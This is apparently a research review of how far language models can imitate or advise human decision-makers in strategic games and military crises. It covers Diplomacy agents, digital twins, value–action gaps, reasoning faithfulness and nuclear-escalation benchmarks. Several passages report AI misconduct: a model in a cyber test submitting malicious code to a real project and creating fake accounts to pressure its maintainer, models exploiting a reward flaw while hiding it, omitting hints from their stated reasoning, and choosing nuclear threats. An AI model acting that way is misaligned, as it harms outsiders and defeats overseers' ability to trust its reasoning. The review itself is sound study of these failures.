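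Gao and colleagues make the same point and say that the result does not indicate how the model would handle a new situation. The match was also unstable. When they repeated the experiment, the model's average request rose from 17.4 to 17.9, and its two sets of answers differed by 0.06, four times the difference between the model and people in the table.

A proper test needs data separate from the training data, and what counts as separate depends on the intended use. Holding out some of the 108 players would show whether the model had learned how people play this game, but not whether it had learned how people reason about opponents, because the hat would pass that test too.

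### Theory-based agents in 1,500 new games

Manning and Horton designed *General Social Agents* around this problem. They use the example of a person dividing $20 with a stranger. If people usually offer between $6 and $9, the prompt "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" will fit the data perfectly but make no sense when there is only $5 to divide. The prompt "you are self-interested but fair" may fit the $20 game just as well and still apply to the $5 game.

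They write prompts based on a theory of what drives behaviour, find the mixture of prompts that best reproduces one set of human results, and check that mixture on a game with different rules before using it anywhere new. For the 11–20 game, the prompts described players who reason to different depths. For comparison, they tried prompts based on historical figures, Myers–Briggs personality types and instructions to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others.

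In four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, the theory-based mixture reduced GPT-4o's prediction error by 53% to 73%. The larger test drew on 883,320 games, generated by combining different ranges, bonuses and ways of dividing the money. Some rewarded cooperation, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss. Manning and Horton picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, their agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited reasoning.

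This is among the best evidence that models can apply something they learned about human strategy to unfamiliar games. Nearly all the games were new, and the researchers had fixed the agents months earlier. The games were selected at random, so the result should hold for the whole set. The result also counts against Teo's pessimism about better prompts, since they clearly narrowed the gap here.

It is unclear whether the agents closed the gap. On average, three people played each game, which is too few to show how human choices split in any one game. The agents beat three rival predictions, but nobody knows how much better a perfect prediction would have done. Random selection supports conclusions only about the 883,320 games from which the sample was drawn, and none of those is a naval standoff.

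### Training on social science experiments

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used data on questions closer to those governments ask. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 American experiments on subjects such as politics and economics. Each experiment gave groups different information, such as different news headlines, then asked everyone the same questions. Earlier attempts to simulate such experiments by prompting language models had overstated the effects by a factor of two to ten and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10% to 32% of the time.

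Their best model was a trained version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. In experiments it had never seen, the distribution of its answers was 26% closer to people's than before this training and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. On their measure of distance from the human answers, a uniform guess scores about 0.2 and the best achievable score is about 0.1. A 26% improvement would therefore take a model that started no better than guessing roughly halfway to the best score. Some of this gain may only restore accuracy lost in chat training, since the researchers started from chat versions of the models, which predict people slightly less well than base versions.

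The improvement was much larger, at 71%, when the model trained on some groups in an experiment and predicted the others. This approach is promising for wargames, where researchers could have experts play a few versions of a scenario and use a model to estimate the results of the rest.

Ordinary training to imitate people's responses gave the most accurate spread of answers, but training that contrasts one person's answer with a different person's predicted individuals most accurately.

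### Copying particular people

An analyst may want to know what one particular minister would do, rather than what ministers usually do. A model can be good at either task and poor at the other. Suppose that 60 of 100 officers would hold fire and 40 would shoot, and that two models have no information about which officers would shoot. The first predicts "hold fire" for everyone, so it classifies 60 officers correctly but misses all 40 who would shoot. The second randomly labels 40 officers as shooters, which gets the overall split exactly right but classifies only 52 officers correctly on average.

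*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made such copies famous. The researchers recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to GPT-4o, which answered questions as that person. On a large social survey, the copies gave the same answer as the person about 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so the researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported the copies' accuracy as 85%.

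The copies did less well in economic games about trust, sharing and cooperation, where the equivalent figure, based on correlations, was 66%. They did best on averages. Across five experiments, the effect sizes among the copies and among the people had a correlation of 0.98, though five data points are few for estimating a correlation.

Later work has been less encouraging about individuals. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "twins" of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins were 75% accurate, but personas based only on facts such as age and income were just as accurate. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2, which explains only 4% of the variation between people. Detailed information did raise the correlation, so the twins captured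 something about individuals, but not enough to predict any one person's answers reliably.

In 2026, Binz and colleagues ran a larger test with less detailed profiles. They prefaced the record of each participant's experiment with the person's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The profiles barely changed the accuracy of predictions (by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). They made no difference even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. The model could usually also see the person's earlier choices, which may already have contained most of what the profile would have added.

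These results give little reason to expect a digital copy of a foreign leader to be accurate. Park and colleagues' participants answered an interviewer's questions for two hours and had no reason to mislead anyone. Leaders rarely give adversaries such an interview, and much of what they say in public is meant to influence what other governments expect of them.

### Adding planning to imitation

Centaur and the digital twins were built only to imitate people accurately. Researchers working on the board game Diplomacy wanted an AI player that could beat most people but still anticipate their behaviour. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and nobody does well without allies. The game therefore tests strategic judgement more directly than most laboratory tasks.

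*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the central idea. The researchers first train a model on human games to estimate the probability $\tau(a)$ that a person would make each move $a$. A planning program then estimates the value $Q(a)$ of each move. The final policy is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

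The optimal policy in preference training has the same formula. Here, a calculated value replaces the raters' reward, and $\lambda$ replaces $\beta$ as the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other six players do, so the program starts with an initial guess of every player's policy. It then calculates the values, updates all the policies, and repeats these two steps many times.

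The imitation model might predict that people play one move, with a value of 0, 80% of the time and another, with a value of 1, 20% of the time. At $\lambda=5$, the second move gets a weight of $0.2\times e^{0.2}$, or 0.244, against 0.8 for the first, so the program plays it about 23% of the time. At $\lambda=0.5$, its weight is $0.2\times e^{2}$, or 1.48, and the program plays it 65% of the time.

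Planning can also improve predictions of what people will do. Suppose the subjects find the better move 35% of the time, more often than the imitation model predicts. The last column of the table gives the policy's average loss when predicting their choices, where lower is better.

| $\lambda$ | How often the policy picks the better move | Loss in predicting people |
|---|---|---|
| No planning | 20% | 0.71 |
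| 5 | 23% | 0.68 |
| 1.3 | 35% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 5.60 |

A little planning helps because people plan too, and a model that only imitates them may miss what they saw by planning. More planning keeps improving the moves, but beyond a certain point it makes the policy worse at predicting what people do. Jacob and colleagues found that in chess and Go, a mixture of imitation and planning played better and predicted human moves more accurately than imitation alone. In a version of Diplomacy without messages, the mixture predicted people as well as imitation did and played much better.

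A model trained only to imitate human Diplomacy players played worse than strong humans, and other players could easily manipulate it through conversation. Meta's researchers gave the example of a player who writes that they are glad the other player has agreed to leave Paris. In human games such a message usually follows a real agreement, so the model may move out of Paris without having agreed to anything.

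In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program only by having it play against itself, and it became better than any human at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full seven-player game, self-play produced a style that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human data. The full game has many stable ways to play, and a player whose style differs from the others' has trouble cooperating with them.

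Two systems from 2022 used this mixture and did well against people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues entered two versions of a program called Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants and no messages between players. Both versions had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero added a language model that negotiated in English. In 40 online games against 82 people, it scored 25.8% on average and its opponents scored 12.4%, where an equal share among seven players is about 14%.

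Those scores measure decision quality and provide little evidence of whether Cicero chose as its opponents would have. Its skill at negotiation is also less certain than its skill at moving pieces. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024), a study of about two dozen games, found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

Cicero's design separates predicting the other players from choosing its own move, two tasks that proposals for AI advisers often conflate. It used a high $\lambda$ for predictions, to keep them close to human habits, and a lower one for its own moves, so that it could depart from those habits when they were a mistake. A crisis adviser would need the same separation. Training on human records should help it predict the other side's actions, but its recommendations need some standard besides what people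 usually recommend.

Diplomacy supplied that standard, because its rules define who is winning. A crisis has no agreed score, and a badly chosen score can outweigh the human part of the formula. Suppose officials would choose a nuclear strike once in 1,000 decisions, and a scoring rule like the territorial score in Payne's tournament gives a strike five points more than the only alternative. The program would then choose the strike about 0.3% of the time at $\lambda=5$ and 96% of the time at $\lambda=0.5$.

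### Records of real high-stakes decisions

Cicero's developers had about 125,000 human games to train it on. Oh and Gobet mention two large studies of simpler strategic choices, one of 90,000 human decisions in 2,400 small games and another of 82.8 million moves in a game similar to noughts and crosses. In all three cases, the players risked at most a little money or pride.

There are few records of real crises to train on. The International Crisis Behavior project, the standard collection, covers about 500 crises since 1918 and roughly 1,100 cases of a government facing one. Psych-101 contains nearly 10,000 choices for each of those cases. Each crisis also happened only once. If a cabinet would have held back nine times in ten, the record shows only that it held back, so a model trained on it cannot learn that there was a one-in-ten chance of a different decision. Kennedy's taped meetings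 during the Cuban missile crisis preserve the arguments for the options he rejected, but few other crises have comparable records, and language models' training data already includes a great deal about that one.

Wargames can add cases in which several teams face the same decision. Kolluri and colleagues found that training a model on as little as 10% of an experiment's data, or about 190 people in their typical study, reduced the model's error in predicting the other participants' responses by 13%. By comparison, the carrier game, which people played in teams, produced only 48 sets of decisions for training.

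## Do a model's stated values and reasons govern its choices?

Training on records of human decisions can bring a model's choices closer to people's without showing how the model reaches them. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model. Chatbots readily list their values, and reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but studies from 2025 and 2026 give several reasons to doubt that these statements describe what drives a model's choices. If the statements were accurate, an officer could use them to judge how the model would act in a crisis that nobody had tested.

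### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked models how strongly they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty or social power, in situations set in 12 countries. The models then chose between an action that served the value and one that went against it. On a scale where 1 means statements and actions always agree, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly scored below 0.25. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 0.653. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

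*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) criticises this study for not measuring the same gap in people. This matters because people often don't act as they say they will. In the early 1930s the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of the 128 that replied said no, though the person who replied may not have been the one who had received the couple. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. An average change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of only 0.36 in behaviour. A model that always acted on its stated values would therefore imitate people poorly, though it might give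 better advice.

The 2025 critique also measured a gap between a model's estimates and its choices in a simple game of strategy. Each player is an attacker who estimates how likely each target is to be protected, then attacks one of them or none. Before any training on human data, the model nearly always attacked the target it had rated most likely to be protected. A model that ignored its estimates would have attacked that target only some of the time, so a rate near 100% suggests that the estimates did influence the choice but in the wrong direction, perhaps because the model misread what it was estimating. Training on a quarter of the records from one experimental group cut the rate by more than half.

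### An attack the model called harmful

A more serious gap appeared in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

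The model's reasoning described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They recreated the situation with simulated tools and edited the notes the model was working from, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

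After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was not allowed. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. If the mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks.

An explicit order worked much better. When the notes also contained a section saying not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but that range is far below the rate without the order. So the model's conduct depended heavily on a written prohibition and hardly at all on the harm it was meant to prevent. In this the model was more like Paul, the naval adviser who goes by wording, than Ines, who counts deaths.

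Six of the seven models in this experiment, not just Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may teach a model to answer such questions well without teaching it to apply the same judgement during a long, difficult task. On the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, the question and the task may bring out different characters. Either way, a commander who gets a sensible answer from a model about whether an option would kill civilians learns little about what the model would do if it were running the operation. The same caution applies to the models that named the risks in simulated nuclear crises and escalated anyway.

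Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons. For example, it noticed that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so finding it should not have made either explanation more likely. But Mythos 5 always counted such evidence towards the conclusion that let the task continue. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found none that favoured the opposite conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning", the psychologists' term for reasoning that serves a conclusion the reasoner wants.

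In a larger test, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges where a similar attack on an outsider was possible. The table shows how often each model attempted the attack and the most common reason stated in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
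| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever attempted the attack, but GPT-5.5 did develop and test one, which Opus 5.5 never did. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, it mostly wrote that the attack would be hard to carry out. A more capable model with the same outlook might have gone ahead, and OpenAI's later models did so more often.

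The low rates of Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but nobody knows whether it would have made them on a live network.

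All these tests involved computer security, and the researchers don't claim the results extend to other work. Nobody has run the equivalent test for military advice, comparing what a model says about an option with what it does when it has an operation to complete.

### Does written reasoning show what caused a choice?

The last column of that table assumes that a model's written reasoning gives its real reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint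 was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

A second experiment trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let them earn full reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more encouraging result in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but some tasks are so hard that it has to write out the important steps. The researchers found that models had great difficulty hiding those steps from a reader.

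This protection is weakening as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Recommending warning shots over holding fire also takes much less reasoning than a long proof, so a model in a crisis may never need to write down the reasons for its choice. In the student crisis simulations, the models most often justified their choices by appealing to stability, but stability could have had little influence on those choices.

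In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on a choice. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a maze where it had to collect a key and open a door. They stopped its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. The average probability it gave its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

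In 753 decisions, the reasoning also announced a choice in words. In all but one of them, the model's preference had settled before the announcement, typically about 500 tokens earlier. The written reasoning still clearly affected what the model did, because when the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the forced move followed the transplanted text. These results suggest that the earlier part of the text often helps to make the decision, and that much of the later part explains a decision already made, as many human memos do.

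The maze study also has a precise measure of whether a choice follows from the model's beliefs. If $q$ is the model's belief about the situation $s$, and $V(s,a)$ is the value it places on taking action $a$ there, the belief–action gap is

$$R=\max_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[V(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[V(s,a)]$$

which is the value lost by not taking the action that looked best. Ines expected six deaths from waiting and two from sending the tug. If she believed those figures, cared only about lives, and still recommended waiting, her gap would be four lives. The measure doesn't ask whether her figures are correct.

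Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its moves. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, which suggests that reasoning made its moves more consistent with its beliefs. But the evidence is rather weak. The inferred values predicted the model's moves in new positions only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so a difference in scale could account for some of the drop. Their simplest examples are more convincing. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then walked into it.

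### People misreport their reasons too

In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested that it had influenced them, nearly all denied it.

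People will even defend choices they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they preferred the face they had turned down, sometimes pointing to features that only that face had.

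By this crude comparison, models that mentioned a hint in 25% or 39% of the cases where they had used it did better than the stocking shoppers. But the models had been given the hint in writing, while the shoppers had probably never noticed the effect of position. The human findings make an expert's account of why a team held fire an uncertain standard for judging a model's account, though they don't show that models misreport for the same reasons as people. Panda and Reddie value wargames for revealing why players decide as they do, but discussions after a game are also somewhat unreliable evidence of those reasons.

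Instructors can partly compensate by relying on an officer's record. A model may also have a long record, but a new version can behave very differently, as happened between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Coherent preferences that depend on the question

A model's explanations could be unreliable even if it had stable values, since the values might show up only in its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for them there in *Utility Engineering*. They described about 500 possible outcomes in words and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then tried to summarise each model's answers by giving every outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that

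$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula used in preference training. If the fit is good, a single scale of value accounts for most of the model's choices.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. The fitted values therefore partly predicted these answers, but left many of them unexplained.

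Some of these preferences contradict models' descriptions of themselves. GPT-4o's choices placed a higher value on lives in Pakistan than on lives in China, and a higher value on lives in China than on lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which examined studies that use survey questions to decide which culture's values a model shares. The models' answers varied a great deal with the format of the question. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and telling a model to answer from a particular cultural perspective had erratic effects.

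Both findings can be true, partly because a model's preferences can be coherent without being stable. Suppose that when asked one form of a question, a model ranks holding fire above warning shots and warning shots above disabling fire. When asked another form, it ranks warning shots first. Its answers to each form fit a perfect ranking, but its first choice depends on which form it is asked.

Averaging can also hide how strongly the order of the options affects a model's choices. A model might slightly prefer holding fire to firing warning shots, but have a stronger tendency to pick whichever option comes first. It might then choose holding fire 95% of the time when that option is listed first and 25% of the time when it is second, an average of 60%. Mazeika and colleagues varied the order and combined the answers, which is the right way to detect a weak preference despite such effects.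 A staff officer who asks once, in one format, will get an answer that depends mostly on the order of the options.

Coherence is also weaker evidence that a model has internalised its values than it may seem. A model could rank hundreds of outcomes consistently because it has learned how people usually rank them in writing, and models that learn better from text would do this more consistently. Finding the same ranking across long tasks, unfamiliar cases and different wordings would be stronger evidence. The AISI experiment tested for similar consistency across two settings and did not find it.

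### What looking inside a model can add

If neither a model's statements nor its choices reveal how it decides, researchers can examine the numbers inside it while it runs. For years, the most ambitious aim of this research, called interpretability, was to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they produce its behaviour.

In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had largely moved away from seeking a complete account of models' mechanisms, which had proved difficult, towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A full explanation of why a model recommended opening fire is therefore unlikely soon.

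Examining a model's internal activity can provide useful, if partial, evidence about what its stated reasons leave out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without saying so.

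A description can mislead a reader even if it contains enough information to rebuild the activity, because the training doesn't directly reward truthful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than only reading it, because the change can show what a representation does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 regarded its situation as a test, the model showed some misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. But in the maze study, editing the model's internal activity gave Okcu and colleagues only limited control over its moves, even though they could tell from that activity where the model was and whether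 it held the key. The information they edited may have played little part in the model's choices, or they may have edited the wrong copy of it.

For a model that advises in crises, the most useful experiment would be to find where it represents the expected deaths from each option, change that estimate, and see whether its recommendation changes. If the recommendation changed across many kinds of crisis, that would be good evidence that expected deaths influence the model's advice, whatever reasons it gives. It still would not show that the model decides as officers do. No one can make the same change inside an officer's head, so researchers would still have to rely on officers' choices and their imperfect explanations of those choices.

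## How could reliability be shown where errors are costly?

If neither a model's explanations nor its internal activity can yet show how it reaches its advice, a commander has to judge it by its test results. These are usually averages, such as 95% agreement with human experts, which can be correct and still reveal very little about the risk of a disaster.

### What a high average can hide

Suppose a model plays 80 crisis games, as each model did in the carrier study, and never makes a catastrophic choice. If the games are independent and the true chance of a catastrophic choice is $p$ per game, a clean record has probability $(1-p)^{80}$. That falls to 5% when

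$$p=1-0.05^{1/80}\approx 0.037$$

At 95% confidence, the record is still consistent with a catastrophe rate as high as about 3.7%. A model with that rate would have a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 crises. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 games without a catastrophe, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

A model can play 30,000 games, but experts can't. Even if the model and 48 expert teams all avoided catastrophe, the experts' true rate of catastrophe could still be as high as 6.1%, so the results would not show that the model was as safe as the experts.

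Extra games are also much less useful if they repeat the same few scenarios. A model might always make a catastrophic choice in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. A tester who picks ten of those scenarios at random and runs each 1,000 times would have 10,000 results and a 90% chance of missing the problem.

Agreement with experts on single moves can also be misleading, because a model that agrees on most moves may still differ from the experts at some point in most games. If it makes the experts' move 95% of the time, and its disagreements are independent, it will match them throughout a 20-move game only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the time. To match them throughout 95% of games, it would have to agree on 99.7% of moves. But disagreements may not be independent. With 95% agreement on moves, the share of games matched throughout could range from zero, if every game contained exactly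 one disagreement, to 95%, if all the disagreements fell in the same 5% of games.

Some disagreements with the experts also matter far more than others. Suppose a minor one causes 1 unit of harm and a needless war causes 10,000. A model that differs from the experts on 10% of decisions, always in minor ways, causes an average of 0.1 units of harm per decision. A model that differs on only 1% of decisions causes about ten times as much, roughly 1 unit per decision, if one in a hundred of those differences starts a needless war.

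The last problem is that one mistake can lead to others. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in 2010 for programs that learn by copying an expert. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver sees how to stay on the road but hardly ever how to get back onto it. Suppose a copier goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in familiar situations. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which is at most $\varepsilon t$, so the expected number of wrong steps in a game of $T$ steps is

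$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The table shows the expected number of wrong steps when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

| Steps in the game | Copier recovers at once | Copier never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

Doubling the length of a game doubles the errors of an imitating model that recovers from its mistakes, and can roughly quadruple the errors of one that doesn't. Ross and Bagnell's result is an upper limit that grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the length of the game, and a government can correct many mistakes in a crisis, for example by withdrawing a clumsy threat. But a test that scores one decision at a time, always starting from a position that experts reached, cannot show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes.

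### 380,000 answers on nuclear policy

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, a much larger test than the carrier game, appeared on 3 December 2026. Scale AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, built it with the think tank CSIS and presents it in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). The paper behind it, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), describes the method and reports several results that change how the headline figures should be read.

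Two specialists in international security wrote 151 short scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far to escalate a crisis, 25 about whether to join an arms control agreement, 25 about how strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme, and 25 about whether to start a nuclear programme. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences, some of which increased the pressure to act. They ran each prompt five times on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the options in random order.

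In the escalation scenarios, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. They chose one of the two nuclear options in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, with both extremes coming from Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never did. But Gemini was also the most likely to avoid escalation altogether, at 58%.

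These rates are far below those in Payne's tournament, where the rules rewarded escalation. But the benchmark asks for a single decision, and Drinkall points out that such tests can miss risks that emerge over several turns.

The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. On average, all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time.

| Model | All five answers agree, escalation | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt | All five answers agree, arms control |
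|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | 86% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 63% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 57% |

Giving conflicting answers to the same prompt is a serious fault in an adviser. For 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, the model also gave non-nuclear answers to the same prompt, so an officer who asked once could easily have received the opposite advice.

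A model that stands in for human experts may have to be inconsistent to imitate them accurately. If expert teams split 60/30/10 on a decision, five teams chosen at random would all agree only $0.6^5+0.3^5+0.1^5=8\%$ of the time. A perfect imitator of those teams would be far less consistent than DeepSeek. We can't tell whether DeepSeek's 43% is too low or too high without knowing how often experts agree on the same scenarios.

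The same gap in the evidence affects the results for different countries. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The sentences that increased the pressure towards a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant for only three models. The difference between countries may not be a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and a model that predicted the same behaviour for North Korea and the United States would probably be inaccurate about both. Some answers about China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

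Jensen and colleagues' benchmark has no answer key, and they did not collect answers from people. The benchmark can therefore measure how models differ from each other and how stable they are, but not their fidelity to human judgement or the quality of their decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to the same scenarios.

A model's results on one subject were a poor guide to its results on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether to build nuclear weapons, every model chose not to at least 99% of the time, but real governments have been less unanimous. South Africa, one of the countries the models advised, secretly built six bombs and later dismantled them. The scenarios don't reproduce South Africa's situation, so its decision doesn't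 prove the models wrong, but their near-unanimity is a reason to doubt that they capture how governments decide.

An earlier study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), found similar instability in written advice. It gave five models a version of the carrier scenario without a menu of actions. Each model wrote recommendations to the president in batches of 20, and a program scored how much every pair differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning of a text produced 0.37.

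Each of the five models gave recommendations that varied by more than synonyms or reordered sentences could explain. Some variation remained at a temperature of 0.2, and even at zero when the researchers reworded the briefing without changing its meaning.

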